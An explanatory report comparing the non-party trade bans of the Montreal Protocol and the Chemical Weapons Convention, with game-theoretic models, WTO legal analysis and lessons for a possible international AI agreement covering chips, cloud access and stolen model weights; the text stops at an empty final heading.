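# Trade Bans on Non-Parties: The Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and AI Agreements

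## Treaty outsiders, trade bans and stolen AI models

A non-party trade ban is a treaty clause that forbids members to buy certain goods from states outside the treaty, to sell certain goods to them, or both. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which outlaws an entire class of weapons, each have one. Almost every state now belongs to both treaties, so they are an obvious precedent for anyone who wants an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence and worries about countries that would refuse to sign.

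A party is a state that has bound itself to a treaty, usually by ratifying it. Signing is only a first step, and some states never ratify. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another, because later amendments added chemicals and governments ratify each amendment separately.

### Why a state might stay outside

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation before it reaches the ground. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used mainly as refrigerants and to blow foam, drift up and destroy ozone, whichever country they come from. A country that phases them out bears the full cost of retooling its factories and replacing its refrigerators, but shares the benefit with everyone on Earth. It would get nearly the same protection, and keep its industry, if it did nothing.

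Suppose there are a hundred identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 10, and each country that does it gives every country, itself included, a benefit worth 1. If all hundred phase them out, each is 90 better off. But a country that does nothing while the other ninety-nine act gains 99 at no cost, which is 9 more than it would get by joining them. Economists call this free riding. If every government reasons this way, no country phases out CFCs and they all end up with zero.

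A trade ban penalizes countries that stay out of a treaty. If the ninety-nine members refuse to trade with the last country, and the lost trade costs it more than 9, it should join. If only five countries have joined, losing their trade may cost an outsider very little, and the same ban would give it little reason to join. The treaty's tipping point is the number of members above which a country does better by joining than by staying out.

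This calculation leaves out a lot. A country big enough to recover its costs from its own share of the benefit would phase out CFCs alone, even without a trade ban. The calculation also omits the money, technology and goodwill that governments get for joining treaties.

A state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps a military option, because it can hold chemical weapons while its neighbours destroy theirs. An agreement to limit AI would have a similar problem, probably a worse one. If members held back the development of powerful systems, an outsider that continued would share in any resulting safety while gaining ground on them. The temptation was smaller for states outside the Montreal Protocol, which could keep a refrigerator industry while others protected the ozone layer.

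### Three jobs for one clause

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a technical note for governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution, gives two main purposes for these bans: to get outsiders to join, and to keep them from profiting by staying out. These can be divided more finely into three purposes, and a ban that serves one well may be useless for another.

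One is to make joining pay, as in the sum above.

Another is to stop leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from members to outsiders. Without a ban, a company could close its CFC plant in a member country, reopen it across the border in a non-party and sell to the same customers. The member would lose the factory without any benefit to the ozone layer. Wildlife dealers did something similar under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. De Anzizu recounts that they routed goods through non-parties to make forbidden trade look legal. The members responded by refusing paperwork from any non-party that had not told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for it.

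The remaining purpose of a trade ban is denial, which means keeping an outsider from getting something it needs to do harm. This justifies a ban on selling the ingredients of nerve gas even if the buyer never joins the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists preventing proliferation among its reasons for wanting every state to join, and says that full membership helps keep chemical weapons from non-state groups.

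If an outsider responds to an export ban by building its own CFC plant, the ban has neither brought the state into the treaty nor denied it the chemical. The ban still limits leakage, as long as members refuse to buy what the plant makes. If the outsider can't build a plant and goes without CFCs, the ban has denied it the chemical, but the state may still stay outside the treaty.

Equivalence clauses also make a trade ban's success harder to measure. These clauses exempt an outsider from the ban if it can show that it follows the treaty's rules, so a state can follow all the rules and never ratify. Counting only members would make this look like a failure, even though the state's compliance helps protect the ozone layer.

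A ban on trade with non-parties also does not restrict trade between members. At the Montreal Protocol's tenth-anniversary meeting, Dowdeswell (1997), then head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), warned of evidence that CFCs made for developing countries, which had later deadlines, were illegally entering developed ones. This leakage was between members, and the proposed remedy was a licensing system for imports and exports.

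Denying goods to outsiders only works if the goods are hard to get elsewhere. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) notes that most of the chemical attacks in Syria after 2013 used chlorine. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and Syria remained free to obtain it. Syria was by then a member, so no ban on non-parties applied to it, but chlorine would be just as hard to deny to an outsider.

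### The two treaties

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect at the start of 1989 and at first required members only to halve their use of CFCs. Amendments and tighter schedules followed. The treaty now covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances and, since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a further 18 gases that warm the climate without harming ozone. According to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, members have phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances. Dowdeswell counted 162 ratifications in September 1997, but UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Parties* (1997) notes that 25 members of the United Nations were still outside the treaty after ten years. The United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions* dates universal ratification to 16 September 2009, after East Timor became the last country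 to ratify. The Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, were the first treaties in the organisation's history to be universally ratified. The Protocol has 198 parties, including the European Union.

Countries took longer to ratify the amendments. By the 1997 meeting, only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The Beijing Amendment, which added its own restrictions on trade with non-parties, took effect in 2002, but the last country to ratify it, Mauritania, did so only in December 2014 (UNEP, 2014). Twelve years is a long delay when the trade restrictions are supposed to penalize staying out, though a country that hardly trades in the chemicals concerned has little to lose by ratifying late.

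The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties. The main earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned using chemical weapons but not making or storing them, and most governments read it as a promise not to use them first. The Convention bans members from developing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to declare what they have and destroy it under inspection. Inspectors use three lists of scheduled chemicals, ordered by risk and by civilian use. Costanzi reports that by July 2023 members had destroyed all 72,304 metric tons they had declared. The Convention had 192 members in December 2017. In November 2026, TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* put the number at 193, a figure the OPCW had already been giving for several years.

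OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) lists four states that remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention as of August 2025: Israel, which signed in January 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which never signed. Israel sent six observers to the Convention's annual conference and South Sudan sent two, while North Korea did not formally respond to the secretariat's attempts at contact. South Sudan has still not joined, although one of its officials told the 2017 conference that it had "no reason to sit on the fence" and had almost completed the process of joining, according to AFP's *S. Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention*.

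All four of these states belong to the Montreal Protocol, and Egypt won a UNEP award in 1997 for its work in carrying it out. They have therefore joined one treaty that restricts trade with outsiders but stayed out of another that does the same. The comparison is rough because the two bans cover different goods, but it suggests that how strongly a trade ban pushes states to join a treaty depends heavily on what they must give up by joining.

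### What a stolen model gives an outsider

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Training the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes months on tens of thousands of AI chips or more. AI chips are specialised processors that do the necessary arithmetic far faster than an ordinary computer can.

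Training an AI model produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having to train it.

A thief also needs chips to use the stolen model. Running a trained model to get answers or work out of it is called inference. The computer must keep the weights in fast memory and calculate with them for every piece of text it produces. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the trillion-weight model needs at least ten chips just to hold one copy. A thief with ten chips can put questions to the model, but needs a data centre to have it do the work of a hundred thousand engineers.

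Stealing a model gives an outsider a capability it did not build. It does not give the outsider the hardware to use that capability at scale, next year's model, or the staff who would know how to make one.

Members of an AI agreement could in principle cut an outsider off from chips, cloud access (renting computing power in someone else's data centre, possibly abroad) and model access (using a developer's model through its service without holding the weights). A state with a stolen copy of a model has much less need of model access, so withholding it is a weaker threat. Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, weaken the threat in the same way without any theft. Chips and cloud access remain valuable to the state, and may become more so, because it now has a model to run on them.

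Model weights also differ from CFCs in that they need to cross a border only once. A country that depended on imported CFCs had to keep buying them, so a ban would affect it with every missed shipment. Chips fall in between, because those already delivered keep working for years. A ban on new chips therefore takes effect gradually, as the old ones fail or become outdated.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

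The trade bans may have caused all, some or none of the growth that brought the two treaties to near-universal membership. De Anzizu writes that the Montreal Protocol bars trade with non-parties and "accordingly" became the first environmental treaty that every state ratified, but gives no evidence that the ban was the cause. States may have had other reasons to join. By 1997 the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay for poorer ones to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, had disbursed more than 600 million dollars. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

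A separate question is whether restrictions on chips, cloud computing or model access could bring in a state that would rather stay outside an AI agreement and use a stolen frontier model. Even if trade bans did bring states into the earlier treaties, they might not work here, because an outsider's alternatives are so different. Restrictions could still work for AI if the earlier bans had no such effect, since AI chips might turn out to be harder to do without than any refrigerant.

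Several kinds of evidence can help show whether trade bans lead governments to join treaties. A treaty's text establishes what a ban covers and when it starts, which can rule out some explanations, though governments may also join early because they expect a ban. A mathematical model shows whether a ban could make joining pay under stated assumptions, and its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign the ban to some groups of players and not to others, so they can say with some confidence that it changed behaviour, but the players are usually students with a few dollars at stake. Ratification statistics cover real governments and can show whether states with more trade to lose joined sooner, but it is hard to separate the ban's effect from that of the money and diplomacy that arrived in the same years. Case histories provide the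 most direct evidence of how a government decided, because they draw on what ministers and officials wrote and said at the time, but a government's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and a single country may be a poor guide to the rest.

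## What the two treaties prohibit

The Montreal Protocol deals with non-parties mainly in Article 4. In the texts UNEP publishes, the article grew from eight paragraphs in the original 1987 version to 26 in the current one, mostly because governments kept adding chemicals and each new group needed its own dates. A government deciding in 1989 whether to join had only the 1987 version to consider, which was weaker.

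### Buying and selling the chemicals

The Protocol groups its controlled substances into lettered annexes. Annex A lists the five main CFCs and three halons, which manufacturers put in fire extinguishers. Later annexes list other CFCs, some solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide and two families of substitutes for CFCs: HCFCs, which still damage the ozone layer, and HFCs, the greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment added.

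The 1987 text gave members one year from the Protocol's entry into force to ban imports of Annex A chemicals from non-parties, and the current text sets the date at 1 January 1990. The export ban followed three years later. For most of the chemicals added by amendment, the deadlines run from the day the new paragraph took effect. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) calculates some of those dates, which appear in the second and third rows below.

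| Chemicals | Members stop importing from non-parties | Members stop exporting to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons (Annex A) | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform (Annex B) | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs, a minor group of bromine compounds (Annex C) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| HCFCs (Annex C) | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
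| Methyl bromide (Annex E) | Within a year of the paragraph taking effect | One year after the paragraph takes effect |
| HFCs (Annex F) | When the paragraph takes effect | When the paragraph takes effect |

Article 4 sets no calendar date for the HFC ban. The ban starts when the paragraphs that impose it take effect, which need not be 1 January 2019, when the rest of the Kigali Amendment did. The World Trade Organization (WTO) secretariat's chapter *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* notes that the non-party rules had little practical effect once every state had ratified the Protocol and its first four amendments. The Kigali Amendment made the rules relevant again because it created a new set of non-parties.

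In UNEP's original 1987 text, the Montreal Protocol's ban on exports to non-parties applied only to developing countries covered by Article 5. These countries use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person and get ten extra years to phase them out. A chemical company in the United States or West Germany could still sell CFCs to a non-party without putting its government in breach of Article 4. According to the OECD, the amendments of 1990 and 1992 extended the export ban to every party.

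### How exports to outsiders count

Industrial countries had another reason to stop selling to non-parties, because of how the Protocol calculates consumption. Members must keep both their production and their consumption of each group of chemicals under a limit. The consolidated treaty text in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so they counted toward its own consumption.

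Suppose a party makes 1,000 tonnes of a CFC in a year, imports none and sells 100 tonnes to a non-party. Under the old rule, its consumption is 1,000 − 100 = 900 tonnes. Under the new rule, it is 1,000 tonnes, although domestic use is the same.

If the member's limit is 900 tonnes, it complied in 1992 but is 100 tonnes over the limit in 1993. Keeping the 100 tonnes at home wouldn't help, because they would still count, so it has to cut production by 100 tonnes. If it still sends 100 tonnes to the non-party, its own users get only 800. Every tonne it sells to a non-party therefore leaves its own users with one tonne less.

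If the customer joins the Protocol, the member can subtract the 100 tonnes again. It can then go back to making 1,000 tonnes, if its separate production limit allows, leaving 900 for its own users. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. The pressure on the outsider would be indirect, coming from suppliers who wanted to keep its business, and the rule did not require anyone to refuse a sale.

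The accounting rule probably also explains why the 1987 export ban singled out developing countries. Their limits didn't begin for ten years, so a rule that used up a country's allowance would have had little effect on them. An outright ban was needed to stop them from becoming suppliers to non-parties. Once the amended export ban took effect, the accounting rule mattered mainly for industrial countries that had ratified the Protocol but not the amendments, because they were bound only by the 1987 wording.

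A developing country that joined the Montreal Protocol could keep buying CFCs legally for years, while one that stayed out was due to lose its suppliers in 1993. Under the consolidated text, industrial countries could at first produce up to 10 per cent more than they had in 1986 to meet the basic needs of developing members or to let members shift production among themselves.

### Refrigerators, foam and electronics

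A ban on trade in CFCs alone would not have stopped a non-party from putting its CFCs into refrigerators and selling the refrigerators to parties. The Protocol's definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals already inside a manufactured product, such as the CFCs in a refrigerator's cooling circuit. Chemicals in a container used only to carry or store them, such as a cylinder, are still controlled substances.

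Article 4 therefore has separate rules for products. It told the parties to draw up a list of products containing Annex A chemicals by the start of 1992, and to stop importing those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. A party that objected to the list did not have to apply the ban. The list became Annex D of the Protocol and has six categories:

- air-conditioning units for cars and trucks;
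- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses;
- aerosol products, except medical ones;
- portable fire extinguishers;
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers;
- pre-polymers, which are part-made ingredients for plastics such as foam.

An OECD study reports that Annex D took effect in May 1992, so members had until May 1993 to apply the ban. A summary box in the study gives May 1992 as the start of the ban, which is inconsistent with both the treaty and the study's own account.

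An embargo on CFCs alone would not have hurt a country that made its own, but under this rule it could lose foreign buyers for its refrigerators and air-conditioned cars. The rule covered only imports, so members could still sell CFC refrigerators to non-parties. The parties never drew up similar product lists for the chemicals in Annexes B and C. According to the OECD, those chemicals would have been phased out before the product bans could start, and the main producers had already joined, so the benefit to the ozone layer did not seem worth the effort.

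Article 4 also required the parties to consider a much broader ban, on products made with CFCs but not containing any. In the 1980s this would have affected a very wide range of goods, because electronics makers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs and food companies used them to flash-freeze food. A non-party would have lost far more from being unable to sell electronics to the parties than from being unable to sell them refrigerators.

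The parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, whether such a ban could work. According to the OECD's summary of the panel's 1993 report, inspectors could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense. In others, including electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFC solvents, no traces remained. Each product also accounted for very little CFC, so the cost of testing would have greatly outweighed the benefit. The parties accepted this at their 1993 meeting in Bangkok. UNEP's *Decision V/17* records that a ban was not feasible "at this stage", and the parties asked the panel to revisit the question at regular intervals.

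The ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them was the most threatening part of Article 4, and it never took effect. A government deciding whether to join in 1990 couldn't have known that, so the threat may still have influenced its decision. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a customs officer can identify the coolant in a refrigerator but can't tell whether a finished circuit board was cleaned with CFCs. A ban on software written with a stolen AI model would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

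### Technology and credit

The rules on technology are weaker than those on chemicals because neither the original nor the current version forbids exports to non-parties. In the 1987 wording, parties "shall discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making or using controlled substances. In UNEP's current text, each party undertakes "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" them.

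Article 4 is firmer about public money, barring governments from offering new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports, including equipment and whole factories, that would help a non-party produce controlled substances. Both rules exempt anything that cuts emissions, such as recycling machinery or technology for making substitutes.

A non-party with enough money could therefore buy a CFC plant from a private company in a member country, as long as that company's government had discouraged the sale and had not helped to finance it. The Protocol restricted non-parties' access to CFCs far more than their access to the means of making them, so the export ban was less of a threat to large countries that could make their own CFCs.

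### Outsiders that comply and members that don't

Paragraph 8 of Article 4, the equivalence clause, allows but does not require members to trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties decides that the country fully complies with the limits on the chemicals and with Article 4. To qualify for this exemption, the non-party must submit the same data on production and trade that members report.

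A non-party seeking the exemption must also comply with Article 4, so it must itself refuse to trade with other non-parties that have no exemption. It therefore has nearly all the duties of a party but gets no money from the Multilateral Fund. A state willing to meet these conditions would usually do better to ratify, but the clause leaves room for one that can't ratify quickly or objects to the treaty for some other reason. The exemption in UNEP's 1987 text covered only imports from the non-party, while the amended clause also covers exports to it.

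Under paragraph 9, a state can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another. By the OECD's count, 47 of the Protocol's 163 parties in late 1997 had not ratified the London Amendment, so they were parties for ordinary CFCs but non-parties for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Another amendment, Copenhagen, left 91 countries as non-parties for HBFCs. HBFCs had no identified uses in developing countries, so the ban on trading them probably gave those countries little reason to ratify.

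Article 4 restricts trade only with non-parties, not with parties that miss their targets. Russia, a large producer, was in breach in 1996 but remained a party, so other parties could still legally trade with it. At their 1997 meeting the parties agreed that a country still making a chemical after its phase-out date must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it. They rejected a proposal to ban trade in controlled substances with parties that failed to set up a licensing system for imports and exports. A state worried only about the non-party trade ban could in principle have ratified and then done very little to comply.

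### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

The Convention's trade rules are in its Verification Annex, which mostly describes declarations and inspections. The annex has separate trade rules for each of the three schedules of chemicals.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that armies have made into weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and others that pose a similar risk. A member may transfer them only to another member, and only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes or for protective work such as testing gas masks and antidotes. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, and the recipient may not pass the chemical to a third country. No member may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes. The ban on transfers to non-members had no waiting period and has applied since the treaty took effect on 29 April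 1997.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are dangerous, or can be turned into something dangerous, but also have some commercial use. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by the OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, gives the examples of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient that textile makers use in dyeing, and dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant. Members may send these chemicals only to other members and receive them only from other members. This rule took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the Convention did. Because the three years ran from the Convention's start date rather than from each state's ratification, a country that joined in 2005 had to apply the ban at once.

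In the meantime, members could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties if the buyer's government supplied an end-use certificate. The certificate had to state the types and quantities of the chemicals, what the buyer would use them for, and the end users' names and addresses. It also had to include a promise that nobody would use the chemicals for a prohibited purpose or pass them on.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Manufacturers use phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, to make plastics, and they use triethanolamine in cosmetics and cement. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if they get an end-use certificate and take the necessary steps to ensure the buyer uses the chemicals only for permitted purposes. The treaty does not restrict buying them from non-members.

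The negotiators left open whether to go further, requiring members to consider, five years after the Convention took effect, whether Schedule 3 sales to non-parties needed other measures. In OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001), the members kept the certificates and asked the organisation's Executive Council to look into stricter measures. According to the OPCW's report of the 2003 review conference, the question was still before the Council, and the conference asked it to weigh the benefits for non-proliferation and membership against the economic consequences. Rautenbach and Kumar, writing some twenty years later, still describe Schedule 3 trade with non-parties as permitted. The members appear to have abandoned the idea of a ban without formally rejecting it.

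Read strictly, the Schedule 2 ban would have stopped members from selling non-parties any product containing even traces of a listed chemical. In May 2000, less than three weeks after the ban began, the members adopted OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000). It exempts products containing 1 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 chemical that is itself toxic, or 10 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor, an ingredient for making something toxic. A dyeing mixture can therefore be sold to a non-party if it contains no more than 10 per cent thiodiglycol, which is a precursor. Consumer goods in retail packaging are exempt at any concentration. For Schedule 3, the 2001 decision waived the certificate for consumer goods and for products with 30 per cent or less of a listed chemical, but let each member set stricter rules.

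National governments turned these rules into law, and some added to them. An American rule of May 1999 (Federal Register 1999) required exporters to obtain the end-use certificates and send copies to the Department of Commerce. It also required licences for exporting the technology to produce certain Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals.

The members plainly hoped that the restrictions would lead more states to join. The 2001 decision on Schedule 3 refers to the contribution that such measures make to "promoting universal adherence to the Convention". Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures have effectively made that contribution, but they offer no evidence for it. This is open to doubt, because the Convention's first 87 parties all joined at least three years before the Schedule 2 ban began. They may have anticipated the ban, but they had not yet lost any trade to it.

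### How the two bans compare

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs, many of them in mass use when the ban began | Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals, with little or modest commercial use |
| Direction | Imports and exports | Imports and exports for Schedules 1 and 2; certificates for Schedule 3 exports |
| Delay after entry into force | One year for imports of the main CFCs and halons, four for exports | None for Schedule 1, three years for Schedule 2 |
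| Products | Imports of six listed categories containing CFCs or halons; no ban on goods merely made with them | Mixtures above 1 or 10 per cent for Schedule 2; retail goods exempt |
| Equivalence clause | Yes, by decision of a meeting of the parties | None |

The Montreal Protocol's ban covered chemicals that whole industries depended on. The OECD quotes an estimate that Americans in 1987 had more than $128 billion of installed equipment that relied on CFCs. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is strictest for chemicals that are hardly traded. Schedule 3 contains the chemicals that industry makes by the thousand tonnes, and non-parties can still buy them with a certificate. This is a sensible way to keep weapons ingredients away from a country without crippling its industry, but it puts little economic pressure on the country to join.

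A non-party's conduct also matters less under the Convention than under the Montreal Protocol. While Israel remains outside the Convention, members could not sell it thiodiglycol in bulk even if it followed all the treaty's rules. The end-use certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals covers what the buyer does with one shipment, not whether the country follows those rules. The Convention lacks an equivalence clause for a practical reason: compliance is harder to check from outside. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could judge a non-party largely by its production and trade figures. Members of the Convention would need to send inspectors to judge whether a country has secret chemical weapons, and a state that admits inspectors on the Convention's terms has already accepted the most intrusive part of membership.

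### The objection from world trade law

Both bans seem to break the basic rules of world trade. The WTO administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Suppose countries A, B and C all belong to the WTO, but only A and C have ratified the London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. A must refuse methyl chloroform from B but may accept it from C.

If country A bans a chemical from country B but admits it from country C, B could complain under three articles of the GATT. Article I requires a member to extend any advantage it gives to one country's product to the same product from every other member, and A has given C's chemical an advantage by letting it in. Article XI forbids import and export bans and, with a few exceptions, allows governments to restrict trade only through duties, taxes and other charges. Article XIII requires any restriction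 to apply equally to all countries. A ban on selling AI chips to states outside an agreement would be open to the same three complaints, since chips are goods.

A's main defence would be the general exceptions in Article XX, which allow governments to take measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Governments may also take measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if they restrict domestic production or consumption as well. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

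The OECD lists several points in the Protocol's favour. Ozone depletion harms health, and the ozone layer is an exhaustible resource. The controls rest on international scientific assessments and a broad consensus among governments, and the parties restrict their own use of the chemicals. The equivalence clause is especially useful because a non-party that complies can get an exemption, so a party can say that it treats non-parties differently based on their conduct rather than on whether they have signed.

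A would find it harder to show that the ban was "necessary". Earlier WTO panels had refused to accept a measure as necessary when the government had a reasonable alternative that interfered less with trade. B could argue that money was such an alternative, since the Multilateral Fund was already paying countries to give up the same chemicals. A would reply that payments alone do not stop a factory from moving to a country outside the treaty, and nobody knows which argument a panel would have accepted.

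UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* records that the Protocol's members concluded that the bans on the chemicals did not appear to conflict with GATT rules. They found no specific conflict over products either, but thought that carrying out those provisions might cause problems. They also heard a warning that restrictions on goods made with CFCs would be hard to justify if nobody could identify those goods. Their opinion carries less weight than a ruling would, because these governments were judging a clause they had written or accepted.

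The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalence clause and doesn't conserve a natural resource, although GATT's exception for human life and health might apply. Rautenbach and Kumar point out that the Convention's preamble supports free trade in chemicals, but that wouldn't help a member against a complaint from an outsider. Its members would more naturally rely on GATT Article XXI, the security exception. This lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or other goods that supply a military, or a war or other emergency in international relations. Article XXI also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels can check whether one of these situations exists and need not take a government's word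 for it. A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would probably depend on the same article, and its defenders would have to show that the chips serve a military or that an emergency exists.

A 1997 OECD study found no formal dispute, in the WTO or elsewhere, over the trade clauses of any environmental treaty. This offers some reassurance to anyone drafting a similar ban, but not much, because the states still outside the Montreal Protocol had little reason to bring a case. Only 24 remained by then, with about 120 million people between them. Most were newly formed or at war, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. Bringing a case would also have meant attacking a popular treaty. Every state later ratified the Protocol, which left no non-party to challenge it. An AI agreement that began with a few members and left out a large chip buyer would be much more likely to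 face a challenge.

Governments can also agree in advance which treaty takes precedence. The OECD notes that the North American Free Trade Agreement gave the dispute procedures of certain environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, precedence over its own. Such a provision binds only the countries that have agreed to it, so it would not apply to a country that had joined neither agreement.

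Services such as cloud computing fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It has a rule against favouring one member's services and suppliers over another's but, unlike the GATT, no general prohibition on export bans. Its market access rules apply only to the kinds of service that each government has chosen to list, and they protect foreign companies that want to sell in that government's market. A government that stops its own cloud companies from serving customers in a non-party is restricting its own suppliers. The non-party loses as a buyer, and the GATS protects buyers much less than sellers. The GATS also has exceptions for health and security. A non-party would therefore probably find it harder to challenge a ban on cloud access than a ban on the chips themselves.

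## Theory and laboratory tests of trade bans as a reason to join

In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), the economist Scott Barrett found that a clause like Article 4 can get every country to contribute to a shared benefit such as protecting the ozone layer, if the threat to restrict trade is credible and the treaty also has a rule that coordinates countries' decisions to join. He developed the argument in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg later tested parts of it on students.

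When the threat of a trade ban in Barrett's model succeeds, members never carry it out, because every country joins. This makes the real treaties hard to study, since there would be no record of refused shipments whether a ban had worked perfectly or had never been needed.

### Why few states join without a ban

If a treaty has no trade ban, the only way its members can punish a country that leaves is to give up on the treaty themselves. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls this collective reciprocity. It is a weak punishment because it hurts everyone, and it gets weaker as the treaty grows, since one departure from a large treaty is unlikely to make it collapse.

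Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use an example to show how small such a treaty can be. A country that does nothing keeps 5. A country that contributes gives up the 5 but provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If three countries form a treaty, each gets 6. If one of them leaves, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to contribute, so they stop, and the country that left gets 5 instead of the 6 it would have had by staying.

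With four members, each gets 8. If one leaves, it keeps its 5 and still gets 6 from the other three, who have reason to continue, for a total of 11. Any member beyond the third gains by leaving in the same way, so the treaty ends up with three members no matter how many more countries there are.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this kind of theory in the laboratory in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* and largely confirmed its pessimistic predictions. Only a few players formed a coalition under rules like these. Players often came close to the best possible result when they all had to negotiate a lowest common denominator, but nobody can force sovereign states to take part in such negotiations.

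### A hundred equal states

A trade ban changes the calculation. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method is Barrett and Dannenberg's.

Suppose there are 100 equal states, each trading with all the others. Joining the treaty lowers a state's payoff by 8, after counting its share of the benefit from its own efforts. Members may not trade with non-members, and each trading relationship this ends lowers both states' payoffs by 0.2. The benefit from other states' efforts doesn't affect the decision, because a state gets it whether or not it joins.

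Now take one state, and let *k* be the number of others that have already joined. If it stays out, it loses its trade with those *k* members, which costs it 0.2*k*. If it joins, it pays 8 and loses its trade with the 99 − *k* states still outside. Joining pays when

0.2*k* > 8 + 0.2(99 − *k*)

This simplifies to 0.4*k* > 27.8, so *k* must be more than 69.5. The tipping point is 70 other members.

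| Other states inside | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 0 | Stay out |
| 20 | 23.8 | 4 | Stay out |
| 50 | 17.8 | 10 | Stay out |
| 69 | 14 | 13.8 | Stay out |
| 70 | 13.8 | 14 | Join |
| 99 | 8 | 19.8 | Join |

Two outcomes are stable. When no state has joined, none wants to go first, and when all have joined, none wants to leave, because leaving saves a state 8 but loses it 19.8. A treaty with 40 members would lose them, because each would do better outside, while a treaty with 80 would attract the remaining 20 states. In practice, the lower outcome would probably be a handful of members rather than none, since a few states may gain enough to act alone.

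The tipping point equals half the number of other states, plus the cost of joining divided by twice the loss per severed relationship. Here that is 49.5 + 8/0.4 = 69.5. If the loss per severed relationship were only 0.1, the tipping point would rise to 89.5. If it were 0.08, a state facing a ban by all 99 others would lose 7.92, which is less than the 8 it saves by staying out. There would then be no tipping point, and the ban could not bring every state into the treaty.

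According to the formula, the tipping point can't fall below half the other states, even when joining costs almost nothing, because a state that joins while most of the world is outside loses most of its trade. If the ban hurt only outsiders, joining would be worthwhile once 0.2*k* exceeded 8, which requires 41 other members instead of 70.

Because of this difference, Barrett and Dannenberg object to an influential 2015 proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a "climate club" whose members would tax imports from countries without a carbon tax. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep this promise. An outright ban already ends the trade for both buyer and seller, so retaliation hardly matters.

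The high tipping point also makes joining risky. A government with no idea what others will do might guess that about half of them will join. In the example, that is 49 or 50 states, well short of the tipping point of 70, so staying out is safer, even though every state may be better off if all join.

### Getting the first seventy

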